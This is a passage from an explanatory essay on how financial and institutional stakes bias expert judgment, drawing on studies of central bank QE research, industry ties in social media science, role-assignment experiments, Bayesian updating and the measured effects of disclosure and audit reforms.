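This link is fragile. It comes from 33 cases, all authors who stayed in central banking and had a recorded career change within five years. When Fabo and colleagues added authors with no recorded change, the link was no longer significant. They also found no link between careers and estimates of the effect on prices, although central bankers and academics disagree most about prices. Career incentives therefore can't easily explain the whole gap.

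The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, offers a different test because its leaders publicly opposed the European Central Bank's QE. Its researchers put the peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points lower than academics did, while researchers at other euro-area central banks put it 0.44 points higher. We would expect this pattern if economists leaned towards their managers' opinions. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, and the bank may have hired economists who were already sceptical of QE.

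Central bank managers have the opportunity to influence research. Fabo and colleagues surveyed 24 central banks. At 16 of them, the head of research always has to approve papers before release. At 18, managers at least sometimes reject a paper because its results are not robust or not significant. This practice could produce a gap even if nobody at the bank favoured QE, because papers that found no clear effect would be less likely to be released. It might help explain why every central bank paper in the sample found a significant effect on output. However, the banks that answered the survey overlap only modestly with those whose economists wrote the papers.

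Central bankers were no more optimistic about their own bank's QE than about other banks' programmes, which counts against simple loyalty to an employer as the explanation. Few papers studied more than one country, so the test could have missed a difference. The result is also what we would expect if central bankers in general believed in this kind of policy, and Fabo and colleagues accept that people who believe in it may be more likely to join a central bank.

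### Whether outliers, quality or methods explain the gap

Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, argued that a few extreme papers accounted for much of the difference. The original analysis used ordinary regression, which squares the distance between each paper and the fitted line. A paper four points from the line therefore counts 16 times as much as a paper one point away. Weale and Wieladek repeated the analysis with median regression, which doesn't square the distances, and with methods that give very distant papers little or no weight.

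With median regression, the gaps shrank by about half on average, and none was significant at the usual 5% level with control variables included. With the other methods, the gaps shrank by about three-quarters and none was significant. The difference in tone remained with every method. The career result stayed the same size, but only one of its 12 versions was significant at the 5% level when the uncertainty was calculated differently.

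The critics also had a stake, which they partly disclosed. Weale had sat on the committee that sets the Bank of England's policy, and three of the 54 papers were by one or both of the critics. Their 2016 paper is among the five with the largest peak effects on output, so some of their methods may give less weight to their own work.

Fabo and colleagues (2023) replied in a second *Fifty Shades of QE* paper that the extreme estimates were not mistakes. All five papers with the largest peak effects on output had appeared in respectable journals, and all ten of the highest estimates came from papers with a central bank author. They also compared the two groups at 152 points across the range of estimates. The central bankers' figure was higher at 151, though most of the differences were not significant. Neighbouring points depend on many of the same papers, so this is weaker evidence than the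 count suggests.

Both sides seem to be partly right. Central bankers wrote nearly all the papers with very large estimates, and ignoring those papers would be odd because they influenced policy and public opinion. The typical central bank paper is also more optimistic than the typical academic one, but this gap is smaller than the gap between the averages and could be due to chance. With so few papers, it's hard to tell whether most central bankers leaned towards optimism or a few papers account for most of the difference.

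Differences in research quality don't obviously explain the gap. Central bankers and academics published in journals of similar standing, and the gap was about the same among published papers. But these are weak tests of quality, because papers reporting larger effects on output were also more likely to be published. The choice of model doesn't explain much either. Central bankers more often simulated the economy from theoretical assumptions, while academics more often estimated statistical relationships in past data, but the gap remained after adjustment for this difference.

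These checks don't show who was closer to the truth. Nobody knows what output would have been without QE, so the academics may have been too pessimistic. Central banks also know more about their own policies than outsiders do.

### Industry ties in social media research

Academics who study social media often depend on the platforms for data, so a company can influence their work without employing them. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a paper as tied to industry if, within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules, any author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or collaborated with its employees.

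By this measure, 49% of the papers had a tie, but readers could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20% of all papers. About three-fifths of the papers with ties therefore gave no sign of them. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Editors with ties of their own handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those editors' ties appeared in print.

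Collaboration was the most common tie, and having once written a paper with a Google employee is a much weaker stake than owning Google shares. But public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in editors' CVs, and they mostly omitted shareholdings and consulting. The researchers haven't released their data because it would identify individuals, so others can't easily check the classifications.

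The study found that industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, such as experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms' networks behave. Research on users is less likely to lead to blame for a platform's design, so the pattern resembles the food industry's interest in exercise. But the companies may simply have supported people who already wanted to study misinformation, and research on mental health, which could also embarrass the companies, had about the expected share of ties. The study didn't measure whether tied authors reached conclusions that suited the platforms.

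### Control over publication and careers

Control over publication and careers doesn't seem to determine the size of the bias. Central banks have the most control, since their managers can stop a paper from coming out and decide whether its author gets promoted. University researchers with food or social media funding can usually submit their own papers, although they may worry about losing future grants or access to data. But the widest gap by far is in the reviews of passive smoking, many of whose authors didn't work for a tobacco company and could have published elsewhere.

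The studies measured different things, so this ranking is rough. It may partly reflect how selectively each institution could choose its experts. The tobacco industry needed only a few dozen willing authors out of thousands of scientists, while a central bank employs economists for many purposes and can't pick them all for their views on one policy.

The institutions also differed in how much they needed the right answer. A central bank that overestimates the effects of its policy may misjudge how much to use next time, and its officials will have to explain the resulting inflation or unemployment. A tobacco company gained nothing from a public review that correctly found its product dangerous, even if the same finding might have been useful to it in private.

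## Experiments that assign the stake at random, and whether they show bias or rational updating

Researchers can rule out selection by assigning a stake at random, so that people with and without it start with the same priors on average. If their beliefs then differ by more than chance would explain, either the stake biased them or it brought them new information.

The stakes in these experiments are small, and most last only a few hours. Some participants own an asset or gain if a particular answer is true, but more have to argue for a side or advise a client.

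### Plaintiffs and defendants who read the same case

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) had pairs of participants negotiate a lawsuit over a road accident. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver he was suing. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. They guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what they thought would be a fair settlement. Then they negotiated over real money, at $1 for every $10,000, and paid legal fees if they took too long to agree.

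Half the pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony, and the other half only after they had made their guesses. Among pairs who knew their roles first, the plaintiffs guessed $18,555 more than the defendants on average, a gap of more than half of the $30,560 the judge had awarded. Of these pairs, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the pairs who learned their roles later.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) compared several experiments of this kind with one of their own and put the effect at $25,491. Their figure is higher than $18,555 because, among the pairs who didn't yet know their roles, the future plaintiffs guessed $6,936 less than the future defendants. A role people don't know about can't bias them, so this difference was luck, and $18,555 is probably the better estimate.

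Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found largely similar results, but with effects about half as large. The effect on guesses about the judge was 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original, and the effect on views of a fair settlement was 0.65, compared with 1.09.

Legal training doesn't seem to prevent the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, in *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure*, write that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness among both lawyers and law students who represented a side.

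People who already know their side read the testimony differently, so it matters when they are assigned a role. In a follow-up experiment that Autor describes, participants who had to list the weaknesses of their own case made much less biased guesses. The others could presumably have found the same weaknesses, but hadn't looked.

### Auditors and agents

Auditors are supposed to check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 professional auditors five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They randomly assigned each auditor to read either that the company had hired them or that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

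This gap is modest and could be partly luck (p = 0.037). But the auditors only had to imagine whom they worked for, and they had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form's title mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Moore and his co-authors then tested private beliefs more directly, with 112 non-professionals. The participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned $3 if it was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the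 buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents had nothing to gain by lying in the private valuation, so most of them probably believed what they wrote. They also underestimated their own bias. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, with a similar result, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

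Money doesn't explain the bias, because agents who received a fixed $9 whatever the price also showed it. Other agents earned more if their client got a better deal, or hoped for a reward that the client could choose to give. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in private valuations among the three forms of pay, but with only 56 agents across six conditions, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment does show that working for one side is enough to change people's beliefs, even without a financial stake in the answer.

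### Learning of a commission before or after judging

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) separated sincere bias from strategic misrepresentation by varying when participants learned about a financial incentive. Participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose, and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. Some learned which investment paid the commission before they evaluated the two, and others learned it afterwards but before they gave their advice.

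When they gave advice, both groups could earn the same commission by recommending the worse investment. Those who learned of the commission first gave more biased advice, though the order should have made no difference if the advisers were simply lying for money. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, this group was also 34 percentage points more likely to believe that the client would prefer the investment that paid the commission. An adviser who has already decided that one investment is worse finds it harder to persuade herself that it is better.

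The advisers weren't paid for reporting this belief accurately, so some may have said it to excuse their advice, but both groups had the same reason to make excuses.

In a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche, advisers who had been offered a commission for recommending one asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it when they had to invest their own money. The Canadian advisers also bought what they sold, but they may have believed in those funds before they earned any commission. Chen and Gesche assigned the commission offers at random, so selection can't explain their result. Their sample was small, at 99 people.

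Some people seem to want the chance to deceive themselves. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, let participants choose which information to see first. Across experiments with more than 9,000 people, over 40% preferred the order that made it easier to distort their beliefs, and 30% preferred the order that made it harder.

### Debaters who argue for a side chosen by lot

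Most of these participants had little experience of the task. Schwardmann and his co-authors (2022) studied people who argue for a side as a serious hobby, at four international debating competitions. The organisers announce a motion, such as one on freedom of movement in the European Union, and randomly assign each debater to argue for or against it. The debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare.

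The researchers surveyed 473 debaters after they had prepared but before anyone had spoken. They asked how likely it was that certain factual claims, each favourable to one side, were true. They also asked how likely the side in favour of the motion was to win most of the debates in the other rooms. They asked about other rooms so that debaters' opinions of their own skill wouldn't affect the answers.

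The two sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7 percentage points on the facts and by 6 points on which side would win in other debates. Debaters' own politics predicted a smaller gap on the facts, about 5 points. But the two sides didn't clearly differ in how they divided money between charities related to the motion, at least before the debate. Preparing to argue for a side may change what people think is true more readily than what they care about.

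An hour of debate didn't close the gaps, although the debaters could name more of the other side's arguments afterwards. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80% as large as just after the debates.

The debaters could win money for accurate answers. At the online tournaments, the prize was randomly either 5 euros or 50 euros:

| Gap between the two sides, in percentage points | With a 5-euro prize | With a 50-euro prize |
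|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Which side would win elsewhere | 9.0 | 5.0 |

The larger prize did not reduce the first gap. It may have reduced the second, but that difference could be due to chance. The test is also weaker than it sounds, because the debaters' bias cost them only about 2 euros on average even when the prize was 50 euros. That estimate measures their bias against the adjudicators, who had no side to argue.

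More experienced debaters had less than half the gap of other debaters on factual claims, but they were just as biased about which side would win. The adjudicators, experienced debaters themselves, predicted the average size of the bias fairly well, so it evidently persists in a community that knows about it.

Believing your own side may even be useful. Debaters who happened to agree with their assigned side scored higher. If sincerity makes people more persuasive, anyone whose job is to convince others has a reason to believe what they argue.

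The effects on the two kinds of belief were about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 60% of it. When the charity choices are included, the average effect was only 21% of the average in the earlier laboratory experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that publication bias may have inflated the earlier results, and that laboratory researchers may have picked cases with plenty of room for bias. The tournaments are the better guide to how experienced people behave.

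### Israeli voters who received shares

Debaters want to win, but they don't own anything that gains value if the motion is right. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group or to receive $50 or $100 to hold in real Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, which they could trade for up to seven weeks. Participants answered political questions in separate surveys that they didn't connect with the trading.

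The assets reduced votes for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace negotiations, by 4 to 5 percentage points from 36% in the control group. They increased votes for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart the negotiations, by 4 to 6 points from 25%. Voting intentions still differed a year later.

Personal gain is a poor explanation for the shift in the new shareholders' politics. Progress towards peace tends to raise share prices in the region, so the shift was in their financial interest, but a single vote has almost no chance of changing a share price, and the holdings were tiny. Jha and Shayo also made some participants give up their assets before election day, and the effect on them was at least as strong. People with $50 changed their votes almost as much as people with $100.

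Jha and Shayo think the participants changed their opinions because they learned about the economy. Those with assets followed the financial news more, did better on tests of financial knowledge, and came to expect larger economic benefits from peace. Someone who starts reading about the economy and discovers that conflict is more expensive than she thought has a good reason to change her vote. The experiment shows that a small shareholding can change people's political opinions, but not that the new opinions are biased.

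*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021) found a similar effect in England. People who received money to invest in shares moved to the right on questions such as equality and personal responsibility, apparently because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less. That could be learning too, or people may grow fond of whatever they take part in.

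### How unbiased people can disagree

To tell bias from learning, we need to know how far evidence ought to change someone's mind. The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

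Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a new battery is safe. Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that it is, and Ben thinks 10%. The battery then passes a test that 90% of safe batteries and 30% of unsafe ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3.

- Anna's odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. They rise to 4.5, which is a probability of about 82%.
- Ben's odds were 10 to 90, or about 0.11. They rise to about 0.33, which is a probability of 25%.

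Both engineers saw the same test and updated correctly, but the gap between their estimates grew from 50 percentage points to 57. Anna's prior explains all of her optimism, but if she owned shares in the battery company, we might wrongly blame the shares.

People who start with the same estimate can also end up disagreeing if they trust a source differently. Suppose Carla and Dev both think there is a 50% chance that the battery is safe, and the manufacturer publishes a study concluding that it is. Carla thinks the company is three times as likely to publish this study if the battery is safe as if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 3, so her estimate rises to 75%. Dev thinks the company would publish it either way, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and he stays at 50%. If Dev thought that companies mostly publish such studies when they have something to hide, and gave this one a likelihood ratio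 of one half, his estimate would fall to 33%.

None of them has to be irrational. Carla may once have worked for an honest manufacturer and Dev for a dishonest one.

### Priors that look like motives

Psychologists raised this objection to motivated reasoning in the 1970s, and several researchers have since made it more precise. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticised a common type of political experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants a study that supports one party's position or the other's, then ask them to rate its quality. Each party's supporters tend to rate the study higher when it agrees with them.

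In such experiments, researchers randomly assign the study each person sees, but not the party that person supports. Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs, and it can be reasonable to doubt a study because it contradicts what you have good reason to believe. A physicist who reads that someone has built a perpetual motion machine will look for the mistake, whether or not she wants the machine to work. The marks participants give could therefore reflect their prior beliefs, their party loyalty, or both.

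The political scientist Andrew Little (2025), in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*, showed that under a natural model of motivated reasoning, an unmotivated person with a different prior could arrive at any belief that a motivated person does. Suppose Ben wants the battery to be safe, and this doubles his odds that it is. After the test, his odds are 0.11 × 3 × 2, or about 0.67, which is a probability of 40%. Someone with no such wish who started at 18% would also reach 40% after the same test, so an observer who saw only their final beliefs couldn't tell which of them was motivated.

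Rational updating can also look like overconfidence. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, showed that most people can rationally think they are better than average. Imagine that half of all drivers are careful and have a 10% chance of an accident, while the other half are careless and have a 50% chance. None of them knows which kind they are. Of 100 drivers, 45 careful ones and 25 careless ones will avoid an accident. Each of these 70 should then conclude that they have a 64% chance (45/70) of being careful. A survey would find that 70% of drivers think they are probably in the better half, even though their reasoning is rational.

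Similarly, if most companies have had a few good years and a minority have had a disaster, most employees could reasonably think that their own employer is better than average. That doesn't explain why Google's staff overestimated their chances of meeting deadlines, because Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared those forecasts with what happened.

These criticisms apply most strongly to studies that compare people who already held different views. For example, authors with and without ties to the makers of calcium-channel blockers may have had different priors before the companies paid any of them. The criticisms apply much less to experiments that randomise the stake, because the groups then have the same priors on average.

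### A test that cancels out the prior

Nobody can randomly assign a person's politics, so Michael Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed a test that works whatever people believed beforehand. He asked participants factual questions on politically charged topics such as crime and climate change. For each question, they gave a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low.

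They then saw a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from one of two sources, one that always told the truth and one that always lied, and participants judged how likely it was that it came from the truthful one.

Suppose someone puts a crime rate at 400, believes there is a 50% chance that the true rate is higher, and receives a message that it is higher. By her estimate, the truthful source and the lying source would each send this message half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the message gives her no evidence about which source sent it, whatever her politics and however strong her prior.

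People trusted a message more when it suited their party, whereas under Bayes' rule they would have trusted both kinds of message equally. The test relies on people reporting the true median of their beliefs, but different priors can't explain the result as they can in the older experiments. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, although the motive here is political loyalty rather than money.

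### Stakes that had no effect

Other experiments found no sign of motivated reasoning, so wanting something to be true is apparently not always enough to cause it. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler ran a similar test with more than 1,500 participants, on topics such as cancer survival and infant mortality. Nearly everyone would like the news on these topics to be good, but people didn't trust good news more than bad. He could rule out an effect even a third as large as the effect for political topics.

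The results for money are mixed. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Mayraz showed participants charts of past prices and asked them to predict a later price. Participants were randomly assigned to earn more if that price was high or if it was low. They also earned a bonus for accuracy, so those who gained from a high price had a reason to hedge by predicting a low one. They still predicted higher prices than those who gained from a low price, and larger accuracy bonuses didn't reduce the bias. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a shareholder's position.

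By contrast, Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, found that participants on average updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires and gave good news no extra weight. They stood to win more money if one state of affairs was true than if another was, and they received a series of clues about which was true.

*A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested about 4,000 American adults. Some could only choose which climate organisation would receive $20, while others could also keep the money. People who wanted to keep it had a reason to tell themselves that humans aren't causing climate change, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

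Kunda's claim that people need a justification for what they want to believe may explain why these results differ. A price chart can support many predictions, but Barron's clues had a known reliability, which left little to interpret. Most American adults had heard the arguments about climate change many times before they were offered $20. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and nobody has tested it by varying ambiguity across all three settings.

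### Which gaps rational updating can explain

| Experiment | What chance decided | Payment for accuracy | Gap | Could it be rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | Whether people knew their side before reading | $1 | $18,555 in guesses about a $30,560 award | No |
| Moore and colleagues, second experiment | Whether agents worked for the buyer or the seller | $3 | $7.8 million on a $14 million company | Hardly |
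| Gneezy and colleagues | When advisers learned of the commission | None for the belief | 34 percentage points | Hardly |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Which side debaters argued | 5 to 50 euros | 6 to 7 percentage points | Only in small part |
| Jha and Shayo | Whether voters received assets | None | 4 to 6 percentage points | Yes |

The lawsuit is the simplest case. Both sides had the same priors on average and read the same pages, and being assigned to a side is no evidence about what a judge in Texas decided. The agents valuing a company also saw their own client's opinion, but they should have given it little weight, because the client had read the same material and had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

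The debaters are a harder case because they spent 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side and so had different information. A perfectly rational debater would still have allowed for the fact that she had found mostly favourable arguments because she had looked for them, and that the other side was finding its own. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this one-sided search explains part of the bias. The rest can't simply be due to a lack of opposing arguments, since the gap remained after the debaters had listened to them for an hour.

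So the debaters were biased, but this may not have been motivated reasoning in the strict sense. People who collected evidence for one side because it was their job, and then forgot how they had collected it, could make the same mistake without wanting either answer to be true. The distinction matters less to someone relying on an expert's judgment than to psychologists, because the judgment is wrong either way. But it affects what would help, because removing the expert's financial stake won't correct a bias that comes from years of preparing one side's case.

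The experiments provide stronger evidence that acting for a side changes people's beliefs than that owning something does. Babcock, Moore and Schwardmann, each with colleagues, found a bias among people who had to represent a side, even when they were paid for accuracy. Mayraz found a bias among people who only stood to gain from an answer, but Barron did not, and neither did Stoetzer and Zimmermann. Most employees with shares both represent a side and stand to gain.

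### From an afternoon to a career

These effects may be smaller in a real career. The replication of the lawsuit experiment found an effect half the size of the original, and the debaters' bias was about a fifth of the laboratory average. Experienced debaters were less biased about facts. Professionals also know far more about their field than anyone can learn from 27 pages, so a new stake should change their minds less. An expert whose mistakes become public may also lose a reputation worth much more than a 50-euro prize.

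But a career lasts much longer than an experiment. The debaters argued each motion for about an hour, and part of the effect remained the next day. An employee may argue for the same product every week for ten years, among colleagues who do the same, and hear most of the evidence from people with the same stake. Feedback is also slow in many fields. Most of the Canadian advisers didn't discover that their funds were poor, although they had decades to do so.

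The experiments don't show what happens when the sums are very large. Doubling the assets given to Israeli voters made little difference, and neither did changing how agents were paid, but these changes ranged from only a few dollars to fifty. Someone whose shares would pay for a house has a much stronger reason both to want good news about the company and to find out whether it is true. Nobody has randomly given experts a fortune that depends on one answer, let them work on the question for years and then measured their beliefs.

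## Safeguards and their measured effects

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. With disclosure, the audience learns about the expert's stake, but the expert keeps it. Other safeguards remove the stake, change who pays the expert, or make the expert commit to a method before seeing the results.

### Disclosure when the expert keeps the stake

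*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest by having students estimate the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the procedure. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to another student, the guesser, who saw it for only about ten seconds from three feet away. Guessers earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more if the guesser was accurate, but others earned more if the guesser's estimate was too high. In one of the groups with this conflict, a note under the advice disclosed it.

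The jars held $18.16 on average:

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The guessers seem to have trusted the advice less after disclosure, since their estimates were $7.64 away from it on average, compared with $5.17 without disclosure. But they didn't adjust enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their errors grew. Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to give the advice less weight and wanted to compensate, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

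People in this experiment tended to underestimate the jars' value, so some of the exaggerated advice was accidentally close to the truth. To avoid this problem, Cain and his co-authors ran a second experiment with houses in Pittsburgh, which people valued more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when the conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

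The advisers in the coin experiment mostly knew they were exaggerating. They were also paid for accurate private estimates, and those estimates differed by little more than a dollar between the groups. The experiment therefore concerns deliberate exaggeration, and disclosure may do even less about sincere bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient gets no such clue from a doctor who discloses her shares but sincerely believes in the product.

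*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they could compare it with unbiased advice.

### Doctors who read about funding

In a randomised trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors trust a drug study less when they learn who paid for it. They had 269 US internists read summaries of invented trials, which varied in quality and in what they said about funding. When a summary disclosed company funding, the doctors' odds of having more confidence in the results were 0.71 times as high as when it didn't mention funding, and their odds of being more willing to prescribe the drug were 0.68 times as high. The doctors marked down rigorous trials about as much as poor ones, so the disclosure made them more sceptical but didn't help them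 work out which trials deserved it.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read one summary of a real company-funded trial with no disclosure, with the funder's name, or with the funder's name and the authors' conflicts of interest. The summaries came from 75 trials, all with favourable conclusions. On a scale from 0 to 10, doctors who saw both disclosures were 0.4 points less confident than those who saw neither (95% confidence interval from 1.3 less to 0.4 more). Naming only the funder made no clear difference either.

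The two results are compatible. An odds ratio of 0.71 corresponds to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the French trial was only large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.5 or more. Disclosure probably makes doctors slightly more sceptical.

### Disclosure when the expert can refuse the stake

Disclosure works better if it persuades experts to give up the stake. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein had advisers help other people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. Advisers could choose to earn $5 if the estimate was accurate or, with a conflict of interest, $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Of those who knew their choice would stay secret, 63% chose the $10 option, compared with 33% of those who had to disclose their choice. In a repeat with university alumni, the figures were 39% and 16%.

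The advice improved as a result. In the first of these experiments, the advice was 62 dots too high on average without disclosure and 8 dots too high with it. The share of people who got within 10 dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. But when Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers no choice about the conflict, disclosure made the advice worse, as it had with the coins, and the average exaggeration rose from 29 dots to 92.

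Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure in the alumni experiment. Every adviser who turned down the conflict of interest chose to say so. However, the experimenters told listeners when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and people outside a laboratory often don't notice that a disclosure is missing. Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

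The effect seems much smaller among US doctors. Sah and Loewenstein cite a fall in drug marketing in Washington, DC, between 2007 and 2010, when companies had to disclose their spending there, but there was no comparison group. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021, *Journal of Marketing Research*) estimated that national disclosure reduced companies' monthly payments to doctors by only about 2%. Most doctors still took payments after the national database opened to the public.

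When Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed US adults in autumn 2014, about when the database opened, only 5% knew whether their own doctor had received industry payments. More may know now. A doctor who doesn't expect her patients to find out about a lunch has little reason to refuse it.

### Limits on contact and ownership

Hospitals can also restrict visits from drug companies' sales representatives. Larkin and colleagues (2017), in *JAMA*, compared 2,126 doctors at 19 US teaching hospitals that had done this with about 24,600 similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the rules changed. Before the change, promoted drugs had about 19% of the market among the hospitals' doctors. The rules lowered this share by 1.67 percentage points, or about 9% of its original level, while drugs that companies weren't promoting gained 0.84 points.

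Stricter rules seemed to work better. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that restricted gifts, limited representatives' access and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the remaining eight hospitals. Hospitals chose their own rules, so those with stricter rules may have had doctors who were more willing to change. The comparison with doctors elsewhere makes it unlikely that a general trend explains the whole effect.

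The evidence on ownership is much weaker. In 2005, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned its employees from consulting for drug companies and limited senior staff to $15,000 of stock in any one affected company. Zinner and colleagues surveyed NIH scientists for a 2010 paper in *Academic Medicine*. The share with any industry relationship had fallen from 52% to 33%, and the scientists reported no loss of research output, though most thought the rules were too strict. The survey shows that the rules reduced financial ties, but it didn't test whether the scientists' judgments became less biased.

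A 2011 rule of the US Public Health Service, which funds much of the country's medical research, halved the threshold above which a university must review a researcher's financial interest, from $10,000 to $5,000. Universities must review equity in a private company whatever its value. The university decides whether the interest could affect the research and how to manage it, for example through disclosure, outside monitoring or sale of the shares. The rule would have required the University of Pennsylvania to review James Wilson's shares in Genovo, which it did anyway, but the university could still have let him keep them. There seems to be no study of whether the rule has reduced bias in research.

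### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of any safeguard comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit an independent audit each year. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how auditors were paid.

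Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements they reported. The system already had rules to prevent this. For example, an auditor couldn't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report.

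The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four differences:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the audit found.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat measurements back-checks.
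- In the second year, auditors whose measurements were closer to the back-checks received more money. The more accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at factories under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could check both groups of auditors' readings against the colleges' own. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of these auditors' readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because such readings would not attract attention.

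Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also cut the average understatement of pollution by about 70%.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The difference also suggests that much of the original bias was strategic, because a firm that sincerely misread its instruments would have misread them under both systems.

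Factories in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the final audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, the only ones that faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The estimated reduction of 0.21 also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when their readings are capped.

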